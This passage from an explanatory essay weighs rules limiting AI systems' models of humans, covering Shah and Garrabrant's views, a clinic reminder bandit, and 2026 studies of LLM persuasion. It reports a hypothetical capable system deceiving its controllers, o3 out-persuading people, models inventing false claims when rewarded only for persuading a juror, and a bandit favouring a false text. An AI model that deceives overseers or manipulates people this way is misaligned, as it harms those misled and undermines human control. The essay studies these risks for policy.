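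Shah also doubted that the ban would keep working as systems became more capable. A physics system with its own goals might seek more resources, learn about the people who control them, and then deceive those people. Shah therefore thought that avoiding human models was safer for systems somewhat smarter than people but much more dangerous for much smarter ones.

Garrabrant and Shah did not agree on whether to avoid human models. Garrabrant was unsure which approach was riskier and wanted researchers to work on both, while Shah would not have put resources into avoiding them. But Shah favored steering AI toward tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

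A complete ban seems far too broad for ordinary software. It would cover the clinic's attendance forecasts and McFadden's model of commuters, which are useful and pose little danger. Garrabrant's argument is about much more capable systems, so a ban could reasonably apply only above some level of general ability.

### Drawing the line at transfer or at mental states

Drawing the line at transfer to new situations would match the difference between searching for messages with and without contact with people, since a system must predict reactions to untried messages before anyone can use it to search without contact. Testers could also check a finished system for this ability. Under such a rule, the clinic could keep its table and its partial-pooling estimates.

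However, transfer is a matter of degree. The two-term regression predicts the effect of an untried text, and few people would want to ban it. A higher threshold would probably still cover most general-purpose language models, since even GPT-4 could predict the results of unpublished survey experiments. Such a rule would sacrifice almost as much usefulness as a complete ban. It would also depend heavily on the choice of test, and a developer could pass by choosing messages on which the system does badly.

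Drawing the line at mental-state variables would allow more systems. This line most closely matches the worry about psychological manipulation, because a system that represents what patients fear can look for messages that exploit that fear. But researchers still disagree about when a variable counts as a mental state, even for apes. The same variables help a system treat people well, for example by distinguishing patients who forget from those who don't want to come.

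Persuasion may not require such variables. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, try to win a target's support for one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all the facts and could choose which to reveal, while the target knew only some of them. Revealing the right facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would make a different proposal look best.

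o3 was very good at persuading a program that responded only to relevant facts, if it could see what the program knew and valued. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. But when the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that it can persuade through rhetoric and similar means without planning based on someone's state of mind.

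This shows that a system can fail a demanding test of mental-state reasoning and still be a strong persuader. o3 may still have variables for mental states, since it used the target's knowledge and values well when they were visible. Dezfouli's adversary steered people using a network of at most ten units. A rule that covered only models of minds could miss both systems.

### Restricting what the system optimizes

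Another option is to restrict what developers train or instruct a system to achieve, regardless of what it can predict. One practical advantage is that developers know which results they reward. The restriction would also cover response tables, which can do harm without modeling anyone.

Failing every test for a human model doesn't make a system safe. Suppose the clinic's manager adds a text to the bandit that falsely says, "Your results are worrying. Please come in." If 60 of the first 100 patients who receive it come in, compared with 45 for the best honest text, the algorithm has about a 98% chance of sending the next patient the false text. The table has no information about fear or lying and fails all of those tests, but the algorithm now favors a harmful message.

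Even a well-meant reminder could have downsides that the study's table doesn't record. After Clalit's guilt message, the rate of advance cancellations rose from 17.2% to 26.3%. Cancellations free slots for others, but the rate doesn't show whether some patients canceled out of guilt and went without care. Berliner Senderey and colleagues warn of possible side effects, such as lower satisfaction with the clinic.

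In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases based on historical London trials, with another language model as the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward depended only on how much more the juror came to favor conviction. When the juror was hard to convince, training raised the number of invented claims from about one per game to more than six. The models also invented more claims in two settings they had not trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

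Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from lying. The researchers got the best results by telling the models which strategies were acceptable, training them on a few honest examples and penalizing dishonest strategies. Teaching the models to recognize invented claims did not reliably help on its own.

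The juror in this study was a simulation, and people might react differently. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) found that a persuading model scored about as well with human participants as with simulations based on their profiles. But another language model assigned those scores by reading the conversations, so this is only indirect evidence that simulated people change their minds the way real people do.

A rule about objectives has its own problems. If it banned all training on people's reactions, it would cover ordinary AI assistants, whose developers often train them on human feedback. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training increased deception, so there is reason for concern, but the ban would have serious drawbacks. If the rule banned only training for persuasion, it would miss models that persuade because someone tells them to, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.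 A system might also manipulate people as a means to some other goal, and its developers would not discover this by reading the stated objective.

A harmless objective is not enough either. The bandit that sends the false text is optimized only to increase attendance, which is what the clinic wants. The rule would also have to limit the means, for example by requiring someone to check that every text is true before a patient receives it. This is easy with nine texts. If a predictor searches millions of texts, the clinic could still check the ones it selects before sending them, unless the system writes a different text for every patient.
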